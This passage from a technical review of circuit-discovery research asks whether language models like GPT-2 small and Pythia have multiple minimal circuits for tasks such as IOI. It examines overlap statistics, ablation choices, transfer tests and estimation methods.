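OASR builds on DiscoGP, which learns a mask over the edges. Each edge *e* has an adjustable number l_e. At each training step, the method keeps the edge with probability σ(l_e), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$\text{fidelity} + \lambda_s \times \text{sparsity} + \lambda_c \times \text{completeness} + \lambda_o \times \text{overlap with } R$$

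where *R* is a circuit from an earlier search and each λ sets the weight of a term.

- **Fidelity** is low when the circuit prefers the right answer.
- **Sparsity** is the expected share of all edges that the circuit keeps.
- **Completeness** is low when the rest of the network can't do the task without the circuit.
- **Overlap** is like sparsity, but adds up only the edges in *R*.

With *E* for the set of all edges, the second and fourth terms are

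$$\text{sparsity} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \sigma(l_e), \qquad \text{overlap with } R = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Keeping a new edge therefore adds a penalty of λ_s/|E|, and the overlap term raises this to (λ_s + λ_o)/|E| for an edge from *R*. The search can still reuse an edge if it helps enough with the task.

The completeness term can work against the overlap term. Suppose a model has two separate circuits, and either can do the task alone. If one is removed, the model can still do the task with the other, so neither is complete and the search penalizes both. It favours circuits that contain parts the whole model depends on, and successive circuits may then have to share those parts.

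### Two circuits for IOI

Chen and colleagues found two circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, one with 1,158 edges and one with 1,289. Both scored the correct name above the incorrect one on every test prompt. They share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either circuit, or 4.1%.

The two circuits share 96 edges, about twice as many as expected by chance, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 = 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. The observed count is more than seven standard deviations above that.

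The circuits also depend on each other more than the low overlap suggests. Removing the first circuit from the model reduced accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, although 1,193 of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the second circuit needs some of the 96 shared edges, or it can't work while the rest of the network is running.

Measured by nodes instead of edges, the overlap is 64%. Much of this would be expected by chance, because each circuit touches about 70% of the nodes, and random sets of those sizes would overlap by 54%. Even circuits for different tasks can share most of their components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports overlaps of 62% to 100% between tasks in the Gemma-2 models with one method, including identical circuits for IOI and Boolean logic. The two circuits that Chen and colleagues found differ mainly in their connections, and the few edges they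 share are mostly in the early layers.

### Other tasks and another model

The researchers repeated the search on BLiMP, a collection of grammar tests, and on Docstring. The table gives the overlap for each reported pair, the overlap when they changed only the random seed, and the overlap expected by chance. Except for IOI, the last column is calculated assuming that both circuits are of average size for the task.

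| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap with OASR | Different seeds only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 1.9% |
| BLiMP | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 1.2% |
| "herself" or "himself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 1.2% |
| "herself" or "themselves" | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 1.0% |
| "these eyes" or "these eye" | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 0.7% |
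| the same with irregular nouns | 100%, 99.0% | 6.2% | 19.7% | 0.6% |
| the same with an adjective | 98.5%, 97.0% | 7.5% | 23.5% | 1.1% |
| the same with both | 100%, 99.0% | 6.4% | 25.9% | 1.2% |
| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 1.6% |

Outside IOI, the overlaps are roughly four to ten times what would be expected by chance. They also seem unusually low for this method. Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches for each task, and the first two circuits in each OASR series overlap by 12% to 18%. A figure caption describes its IOI pair as the one with the least overlap, so 4.1% is probably a best case.

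Different searches also gave different circuits in Pythia-160M, the only other model with reported results. These circuits were less accurate than those in GPT-2 small, and the ones for IOI had more than twice as many edges. Average accuracy ranged from 80% on IOI to 93% on the choice between "herself" and "himself", so it would fall short of a 95% threshold on every task.

### Twenty searches

Across 20 OASR searches for IOI in GPT-2 small, only 11 edges appear in every circuit, while 7,382 appear in at least one. The circuits average 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Changing only the seed gave similar results, with 20 edges in every circuit and 6,560 in at least one. Much of the variety therefore comes from the seeds rather than the penalty. On the other tasks, the OASR circuits share between 9 and 37 edges.

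Chen and colleagues take these small intersections as evidence against a common core. However, 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, so 11 shared edges is surprisingly many. The number also stopped falling after the 16th circuit, because the last four all contained the same 11 edges.

Most of each circuit's other edges also appear in other circuits. Twenty random circuits of this size would cover about 14,300 edges, nearly twice as many as these 20 do. Of the 824 edges in the last circuit, 83% had appeared in earlier ones, compared with 22% expected by chance.

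Interchangeable components could produce this pattern. In the earlier example, 40 components form 20 pairs, and a minimal circuit contains one component from each pair. Two random minimal circuits share ten components on average, but with 20 random circuits, almost certainly no component appears in all of them and each of the 40 appears in at least one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* gives a similar explanation for why circuits vary between runs. Standard methods often find only part of an OR gate, and different runs can find different parts.

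Unnecessary edges would also make circuits look different. Chen and colleagues don't show that any of the 20 circuits is minimal, and they acknowledge that the extra edges may be noise. They could greedily prune each circuit before comparing them.

### Do all the circuits contain the same small one?

The 11 edges common to all the IOI circuits score over 90% on their own. Chen and colleagues searched these edges exhaustively, which involves only 2,048 subsets, for the smallest circuit that still did the task. They found one with three edges that scores 86.7%:

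1. from the embedded text to the first MLP block
2. from that block to the value input of head 7 in layer 10
3. from that head to the output

(The numbering of heads and layers starts at zero.)

No edge feeds the head's query or key input, so it can't attend selectively to particular words and probably averages over all of them. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the scores of the names it attends to. If it averages over the prompt, it should lower "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once, and that would usually leave "Mary" ahead. In the full model, the same head mainly lowers the score of the right answer, so the three-edge circuit can be faithful by this test without describing what the head normally does.

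Whether the 20 circuits show multiplicity depends on the tolerance. If a circuit must reach 85% accuracy, the three-edge circuit passes, and all 20 contain it. It is also minimal, because removing any of its edges disconnects the output from the prompt. The 20 searches may then have found the same minimal circuit each time, along with hundreds of unnecessary edges.

Suppose the requirement is 98% instead. All 20 circuits pass, since the worst scores 98.8%. If there were only one minimal circuit, all 20 would contain it, so its edges would all be among the 11 they share. If none of the 2,048 subsets of those 11 edges reaches 98%, there must be at least two minimal circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports only that the 11 edges together score over 90%, so we can't tell whether any subset reaches 98%.

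Even then, the proof would establish only that there are at least two minimal circuits. To prove that there are at least 20 this way, the researchers would have to show that no two of the circuits share a faithful part. The first two share 213 edges, which could contain one.

### Removing the core

Another of their experiments does prove that more than one circuit exists at the 85% tolerance. They removed edges of the three-edge circuit, which they call the core, and left the rest of the model intact.

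| Core edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| all three | 31.2% |

Removing the first core edge from the model leaves a faithful circuit with 32,490 edges. This circuit must contain a minimal circuit, which can't be the three-edge one because that includes the removed edge. So by this test, GPT-2 small has at least two minimal circuits for IOI. This argument holds without assuming low overlap or monotonicity.

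Finding a second circuit does not show that the model has two different ways of doing the task, because the second circuit might be a small variation on the first. For example, it could reach the first MLP block through an attention head in the same layer instead of directly from the embedded text.

Chen and colleagues also asked whether a circuit could do without the core altogether. Removing all three edges from the circuits they had found lowered the average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that couldn't use these edges never exceeded 80%. They then split IOI into its two templates:

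- In ABBA prompts, the answer is the first name: "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to" (Jason).
- In BABA prompts, the answer is the second name: "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to" (Justin).

When run on each template separately, the search found sparse, accurate circuits with no core edges. The researchers conclude that the core looks indispensable only because IOI combines the two templates.

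But splitting the task makes it easier. A circuit can solve ABBA prompts by always choosing the first name, and BABA prompts by always choosing the second, without detecting which name occurs twice. Either rule would score 50% on the mixture. To rule out this shortcut, the researchers could test each circuit on the other template. If a circuit fails there, it solves a simpler task and is little evidence of how many circuits IOI has.

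The failed searches on the full task don't rule out a core-free circuit either. The table shows that removing any two core edges breaks the model. If the test were monotone, this would imply that every faithful circuit needs at least two of those edges, but the template results show that it isn't. The model without the core scores 31.2% on a mixture with equal numbers of each template, so it scores at most 31.2% on at least one of them. Yet it contains an accurate circuit for each template.

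### How much does the test let through?

Accuracy on IOI depends only on whether the circuit gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". A circuit can pass even if it gives both names very low probabilities, or gives the highest probability to a word that the full model would never predict. Zero ablation is stricter in one way, because it removes average values that could help the circuit do the task. But it also gives the remaining components inputs unlike the ones they normally receive, so they may do the task differently than they do in the full model.

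Edge Pruning shows how much the output measure matters. Chen and colleagues ran it with several seeds and two measures of output error. One uses only the right and wrong answers, while the other, KL divergence, compares the model's predictions across its whole vocabulary. Both versions replaced missing edges with values from corrupted prompts, not zeros.

| Task and measure | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Lowest overlap of any pair | Accuracy |
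|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, two answers | 320 | 35 | 644 | 6.4% | 98.7% |
| IOI, KL divergence | 499 | 226 | 787 | 34.0% | 97.0% |
| Docstring, two answers | 1,749 | 329 | 3,241 | 10.9% | 99.8% |
| Docstring, KL divergence | 3,428 | 1,570 | 5,512 | 34.4% | 88.3% |

Their explanation is that KL divergence makes the search keep edges that the model uses for its predictions in general, which makes the circuits look more consistent than they are. Judging circuits on only two answers may also admit some that do the task in ways the model doesn't. The data fit both explanations, because matching the model more strictly requires more edges and rules out some alternatives. If "faithful" means reproducing the model's output, KL divergence is the more relevant measure, and it shows the circuits having much more in common.

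The KL results don't show that the circuit is unique, though. The circuits still differ between seeds, and several searches could find the same edges while missing another circuit. No one has reported how low the overlap can go when OASR's penalty is combined with a KL objective.

Running OASR on a network with reset weights, as Conmy and colleagues did with an early mask method, would be a useful control. If OASR also found accurate circuits there, some of the variety among the circuits it finds in GPT-2 small might come from having 32,491 edges to choose from.

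### Small changes to ACDC and EAP

Chen and colleagues got several circuits from ACDC by changing only the order in which it visits the attention heads within each layer. This order is arbitrary because the heads in a layer run in parallel.

| Ablation | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values from corrupted prompts | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
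| Zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |

About half of an average circuit's edges appear in every run when ablation uses corrupted values, but only 14% do when it uses zeros. The threshold was the same in both cases, so the choice of ablation greatly affects how varied the circuits seem. We would expect some dependence on order if components can replace one another.

For EAP, the researchers changed only the names in the IOI prompts. The resulting circuits overlapped less as EAP kept more edges, whereas random circuits would have overlapped more. This is probably because the additional edges have scores too close together to rank reliably. The EAP circuits also did relatively poorly on IOI, so their differences are evidence that the method is unstable, but not good evidence that the model has several faithful circuits.

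### Why low-overlap circuits might be common

The theorem in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* treats a circuit's effect as the sum of its edges' effects. Suppose four edges increase the right answer's lead by 5, 4, 2 and 1 points. The first and last edges together add 6 points, as do the middle two, so these two circuits have the same effect but share no edges.

With enough edges, such coincidences are unavoidable on a single prompt. Twenty edges allow 184,756 circuits of ten edges, so if we round each circuit's total to one of 1,000 values, some circuits must have the same value. But the totals have to match on every prompt, and two prompts allow a million combinations of values. That is more than the number of circuits, so this argument no longer guarantees a match.

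In general, a match between two circuits of *s* edges is certain if

$$\binom{|E|}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

where *B* is a limit on the effect of any single edge on any score, δ is the largest mismatch allowed, and *D* is the number of scores that must match. *D* is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of scores compared for each. To guarantee low overlap as well, so many circuits must have matching scores that they can't all be close variants of one another.

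This guarantee is too weak to explain the experiments. For circuits of 1,158 edges among GPT-2 small's 32,491, with *B* equal to δ, the formula guarantees a matching pair for up to about 640 scores. That limit falls to about 26 scores if the maximum overlap is 10%, and to only three if it is 4.1%, but a test of IOI needs far more than three prompts. The guarantee is even weaker because the theorem counts just one edge for each head or MLP block, or 156 in GPT-2 small. Matching pairs could be much more common than this worst case suggests, because the totals of real circuits probably cluster instead of spreading evenly over the whole range.

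A more serious gap is that the counting argument gives two circuits that match each other, but both could be equally far from the full model. Chen and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a circuit's scores stay close to the full model's. If each score differs from the full model's by less than half of the right answer's lead, the prediction can't change. The main theorem also assumes that a matching pair with low overlap exists, and the counting argument is meant to show when one does.

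The additive picture may also fail here, since these circuits leave out more than 96% of the edges.

The theorem is therefore best read as explaining how low-overlap circuits could arise. It suggests that alternative circuits should become more common as the number of edges grows, and rarer as the test covers more prompts or compares more of the output. The higher overlap with KL divergence fits the last prediction, since matching the whole vocabulary means matching thousands of scores for each prompt.

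### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads, which can keep a model working after it loses important components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar self-repair, in which a later component compensates when researchers ablate an important head or layer.

Its toy model shows how this relates to counting circuits. A component *x* normally equals the input *u*, and the output is *x* + *f*, where *f* is a second component. In the self-repair version, *f* is 0 when *x* equals *u* and is *u* otherwise. In the erasure version, *f* is always −*x*, which cancels *x* out. In both versions, setting *x* to 0 leaves the output unchanged.

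| Components kept | Output with self-repair | Output with erasure |
|---|---|---|
| *x* and *f* | *u* | 0 |
| *x* only | *u* | *u* |
| *f* only | *u* | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

With self-repair, the two minimal circuits are {*x*} and {*f*}, even though *f* adds nothing in a normal run. A backup therefore counts as a second circuit by the definition used here, whether or not the model normally uses it. With erasure, the only minimal circuit is the empty one.

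Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backups because they are all active during normal operation. This would be closer to an earlier finding, cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, that models sometimes run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel. But the experiments don't clearly separate the two cases, because the researchers test a circuit alone by setting everything outside it to zero, and that kind of damage can activate a backup.

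They also found that removing a circuit from the full model breaks the task, so at least part of each circuit matters in normal operation. For the IOI circuits from the 20 searches, that part could be just the shared core, since removing any two of its edges breaks the model. A more direct test would compare the values of each circuit's components when the circuit runs alone with their values in the intact model. A backup that had taken over would be much more active when the circuit runs alone.

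## When the discovered circuit changes, does the model contain several mechanisms?

Researchers often find a different circuit without trying to. When they run the same method on new prompts, reword the task or change a setting, some of the circuit's edges change. Collecting these variants takes much less work than enumeration, but they aren't a reliable count, even a rough one, of the circuits in the model, because the edges can also change for reasons unrelated to how many circuits there are.

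| Cause | How to test for it | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the search | rerun on the same data, use more prompts, prune useless edges | the differences shrink or disappear |
| A task that mixes several behaviours | score each circuit on the other's data | each circuit works only on its own data |
| Several minimal circuits for one task | score both circuits on the same new data, then search the edges they share | both are faithful, but nothing within their shared part is |

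Rerunning a circuit-discovery method on the same data is informative only if the method has randomness, as mask training does. ACDC and EAP-IG return the same circuit for the same prompts and settings, so researchers have to vary the prompts.

### How much of the variation is noise?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues measured how much EAP-IG circuits change when the data change slightly. They tested IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each task and model, they made 100 new datasets by bootstrapping (drawing prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats) and reran the whole search on each one. On average, two circuits shared only 56% of the edges that appeared in either.

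One reason the discovered circuit changes is that an edge's effect differs from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half its average. When the effects were estimated with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.50 and 0.48, each with a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts. If the measurements are independent, a search that averages over 100 prompts will rank them in the wrong order about 29% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, this almost never happens. If the circuit has room for only one of them, the 100-prompt search will often return a different circuit from the 10,000-prompt search, whether or not the two edges can replace each other.

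Many of the circuits were also unfaithful. With bootstrapping, a circuit's answer differed from the model's on an average of 44% of prompts. For one of the Llama models, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings. The resulting IOI circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. We can't work out how many circuits perform the task by comparing ones that don't.

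The Greater-Than results are more promising. One combination of settings gave a circuit with 10 edges and another gave one with 28. The two circuits shared about three edges, and each disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts. But six of the seven circuits had almost the same error despite their different edges, so perhaps the error depends little on which edges a circuit contains. Researchers could check this by measuring the error of an empty circuit.

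Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with several valid circuits but doesn't prove they exist. For example, the overlaps in GPT-2 small sometimes fell into separate clusters, which could reflect separate circuits or just a few edges close to the cut-off. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 80%.

Better scoring removes some of the variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces CEAP, a variant of EAP-IG. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a component's activity by the average gradient over several steps, while CEAP multiplies the change during each step by the gradient at that step. Suppose the gradient is 10 in the first of two steps and 0 in the second, and the activity rises by 1 in the second step only. The activity changed only when it had no effect on the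 output, so CEAP gives the component a score of 0, but EAP-IG gives it 5.

The researchers drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found from each set. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more, with similar faithfulness. Since both methods used the same model and task, the variation that CEAP removed was probably noise.

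### When one task is really several

A circuit can also change because the new prompts require something different from the model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, study circuit discovery on datasets that contain two different tasks. One example combines addition with entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. They used EAP-IG to select 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model and 0 if it matches an empty circuit.

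| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture does both tasks, but it seems to combine two circuits, which its high scores don't show. Of its edges, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither.

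A mixture like this can have just one minimal circuit. If each task has exactly one, and the test is monotone and requires success on both tasks, the mixture's only minimal circuit is the union of the two. If one task had two minimal circuits and the other had three, the mixture could have up to six.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They created 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentence or asking about the eighth box instead of the first. In up to three models, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant, then tested it on 200 new prompts from another variant. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the other variant's own circuit by more than the expected noise.

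| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in only 43 of the 136 pairs, or about a third. Counting each direction separately, 172 of the 272 transfers succeeded, or 63%. The total also depends heavily on entity binding, which accounts for three quarters of the pairs. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first entity scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

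These failed transfers suggest that the model handles the variants differently, but they aren't evidence that it has several circuits for any one variant, because the two circuits do different things. The successful transfers are more relevant to the count, because if two circuits both work on the same variant, that variant has two minimal circuits unless some of the edges they share are enough on their own.

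Different wordings can change the discovered circuit, as different variants can. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The researchers conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because a task can have endless templates.

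*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) found that IOI circuits in GPT-2 small depend strongly on the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M depend more on small changes in wording. The method traces which earlier components cause each attention head to attend where it does. It doesn't require the circuit to reproduce the model's output, so the circuits may not be faithful.

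Researchers could therefore group similar prompts before looking for circuits, as Rai and colleagues propose. But the number of groups depends on how similar two prompts' circuits must be to belong to the same group. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) divided addition problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each number. It measured how much each edge in Gemma-2-2B mattered for each subtask, then compared the rankings of the edges. With a correlation threshold of 0.4 for counting two subtasks as similar, there was one group. At 0.6 there were about five, and as the threshold approached 1, the number of groups approached 64.

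The groups seem to reflect something about the model. For example, problems whose first number was longer formed a different group from those whose second number was longer, and swapping the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. But no threshold gives the true number of groups.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* suggests defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would make tasks more uniform, but a task could still have more than one circuit, since another set of edges might also be able to handle those prompts.

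Scoring a circuit on another circuit's data can also mislead. The usual score divides the circuit's change in output by the full model's change, so a perfect match scores 1. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 on one prompt and the circuit's changes by 0.21, the circuit scores 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. The same paper finds that extreme scores on single prompts mostly come from small denominators, so researchers should check the difference itself before concluding that a transfer has failed.

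### Different edges with the same performance

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the task the same and changes only how common the words are. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and the correct next word is the target. The researchers divided the words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control set that mixed the bands. They used three datasets for each of these five conditions and ran ACDC on each dataset in five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

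| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

Word frequency detectably affected the edges, but most of the variation appeared even between datasets from the same frequency band. The circuits also worked almost as well on other bands as on their own, so the researchers call their apparent specialisation "phantom specialization". They found a similar pattern for subject-verb agreement, although they ran fewer tests.

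To check that their method could detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall a memorised one. In six models, separate ablations showed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The pipeline can therefore detect different mechanisms when they are this distinct, though it might miss subtler differences in a pretrained model.

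Despite the paper's title, its results suggest that the larger models have several minimal circuits for copying. As with Chen and colleagues' 20 IOI circuits, if there were only one minimal circuit, it would have to lie within the edges that all the circuits share. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. If the test is monotone and all the circuits pass it on the same data, this result means there is more than one minimal circuit.

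In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between that common core and the full circuits. We would expect this if some edges could replace one another, because most of the circuits could share a route while a few use a different one.

The alternatives probably aren't completely separate, though. Removing any of the 75 circuits from its model reduced accuracy to almost zero. If the test is monotone, every faithful circuit must therefore share at least one edge with the removed circuit. The researchers say their results support both unstable extraction and non-unique circuits, but don't establish that the model has several independent pathways. They recommend ablating several circuits together to test for such pathways.

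### The same difference, two interpretations

The two studies draw opposite conclusions from similar amounts of overlap. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different bands overlap by 37% on average, and the researchers conclude that these circuits perform the same computation. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 45% among the variant pairs where neither circuit transferred, and they interpret this as evidence of different mechanisms. Since the overlap is lower in the study that found no difference in function, overlap alone can't show whether a model contains several mechanisms.

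Transfer tests are more informative but can also be ambiguous. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Rai and colleagues would probably count this as one-way transfer, which they take to mean that one mechanism contains the other or that two mechanisms partly overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests instead that the circuits for rarer words transfer better because they are larger and include most of the edges that the circuits for common words need.

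Rai and colleagues kept the same share of edges for every variant, so circuit size can't explain the one-way transfers in their study in the same way. But if a variant needs only a few edges, its circuit will also include many it doesn't need, and some of those might happen to help with a different variant. Pruning the circuits until they are minimal before testing them would remove the extra edges and any help they give.

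In this debate, "mechanism" also means something different from "minimal circuit". Two minimal circuits can carry out the same algorithm using different but interchangeable edges, so a model could have one mechanism and thousands of minimal circuits.

### Granularity changes the verdict

Whether Pythia-1.4B seems to have several minimal circuits depends on whether researchers treat edges or nodes as the components. The core common to all five conditions scored about 12% when they kept only its edges, which suggests that there are several minimal circuits. It scored about 97% when they kept every outgoing edge of each head or MLP block in the core. The circuits therefore share a set of nodes that already works, so the node-level result doesn't suggest several minimal circuits.

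*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares larger and smaller units across six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers scored the units with either EAP-IG or RelP, another fast scoring method, and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. They then measured how much of a typical prompt's circuit consisted of units that also appeared in at least half of the other prompts' circuits.

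| Unit | Recurring share, EAP-IG | Recurring share, RelP | Overlap between the two methods' circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 23% |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 16% |

When circuits are built from attention heads and MLP blocks, the model seems to use nearly the same circuit for every prompt. But for circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's.

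Some of this consistency is almost unavoidable. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks in total, so the top 10% contains about 23 of them. EAP-IG selects MLP blocks almost exclusively, and the model has only 26, so two random sets of 23 MLP blocks would overlap by about 79%.

With neurons, the circuits are specific to the task but differ so much between prompts that a naive count would be close to the number of prompts. That isn't good evidence of 1,000 mechanisms either, because scores from a single prompt aren't averaged, and the top 10% contains at least 22,900 neurons, many of which may be unnecessary.

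The discovered circuit also depends on the method used to find it. At the level of attention heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlap by 23%, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlap by 56%. Someone who counted circuits by how different they look would therefore find a bigger difference between the methods than between the tasks.

The same components can work in different ways, which counting heads would miss. Franco and colleagues found that the same heads receive different signals when the order of the names changes, and that IOI prompts in different languages involve many of the same components but often different signals.

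### Estimating the total from repeated samples

In principle, researchers could estimate the number of minimal circuits the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If they mark 20 fish and 10 of the next 20 they catch have marks, they estimate the population as 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. For circuits, researchers would run two sets of searches and check how often the second finds circuits from the first.

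The studies of variation come close to this idea but don't estimate the total number of circuits. Méloux and colleagues suggest treating their resampled circuits as a first approximation to a distribution over possible circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that more searches could help describe the range of valid circuits.

The first obstacle is deciding when two searches have found the same circuit. One unnecessary edge is enough to make a circuit with hundreds of edges look new. Researchers would have to reduce each result to a minimal circuit and use the same data and faithfulness test throughout. Otherwise they might mistake noise or a difference in task for a new circuit.

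If no circuit is found twice, the formula gives no estimate, but a lower bound may still be possible. Suppose 20 independent searches find 20 different minimal circuits. If there were only 70 in total, each equally likely to be found, this would happen about 5% of the time, so a much smaller total would be unlikely.

Real searches don't find every circuit with equal probability. In the earlier graph, where one central vertex is connected to five others, the two minimal covers are the centre alone and the five outer vertices. Greedy removal in a random order finds the larger cover only if it tests the centre first, which happens one time in six. With 1,000 outer vertices, the chance is one in 1,001. A hundred searches would then miss the larger cover about 90% of the time, and repeatedly finding the centre would suggest that it was the only minimal cover.

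Researchers can correct for this if they know the probability of finding each circuit. They give each result a weight of one divided by its probability, then average the weights over all searches. In the graph with five outer vertices, the centre has a weight of 6/5 and the larger cover a weight of 6. The expected average is 5/6 × 6/5 + 1/6 × 6 = 2, which is the correct number of covers.

In a large network, these probabilities are usually unknown, and there are too many possible orders to calculate them by trying each one. Rare circuits also have very large weights, so the estimate can be badly wrong until the search finds one. Weighting also can't account for circuits that a search never finds, such as the five minimal circuits in the XOR network, which greedy removal misses in every order.
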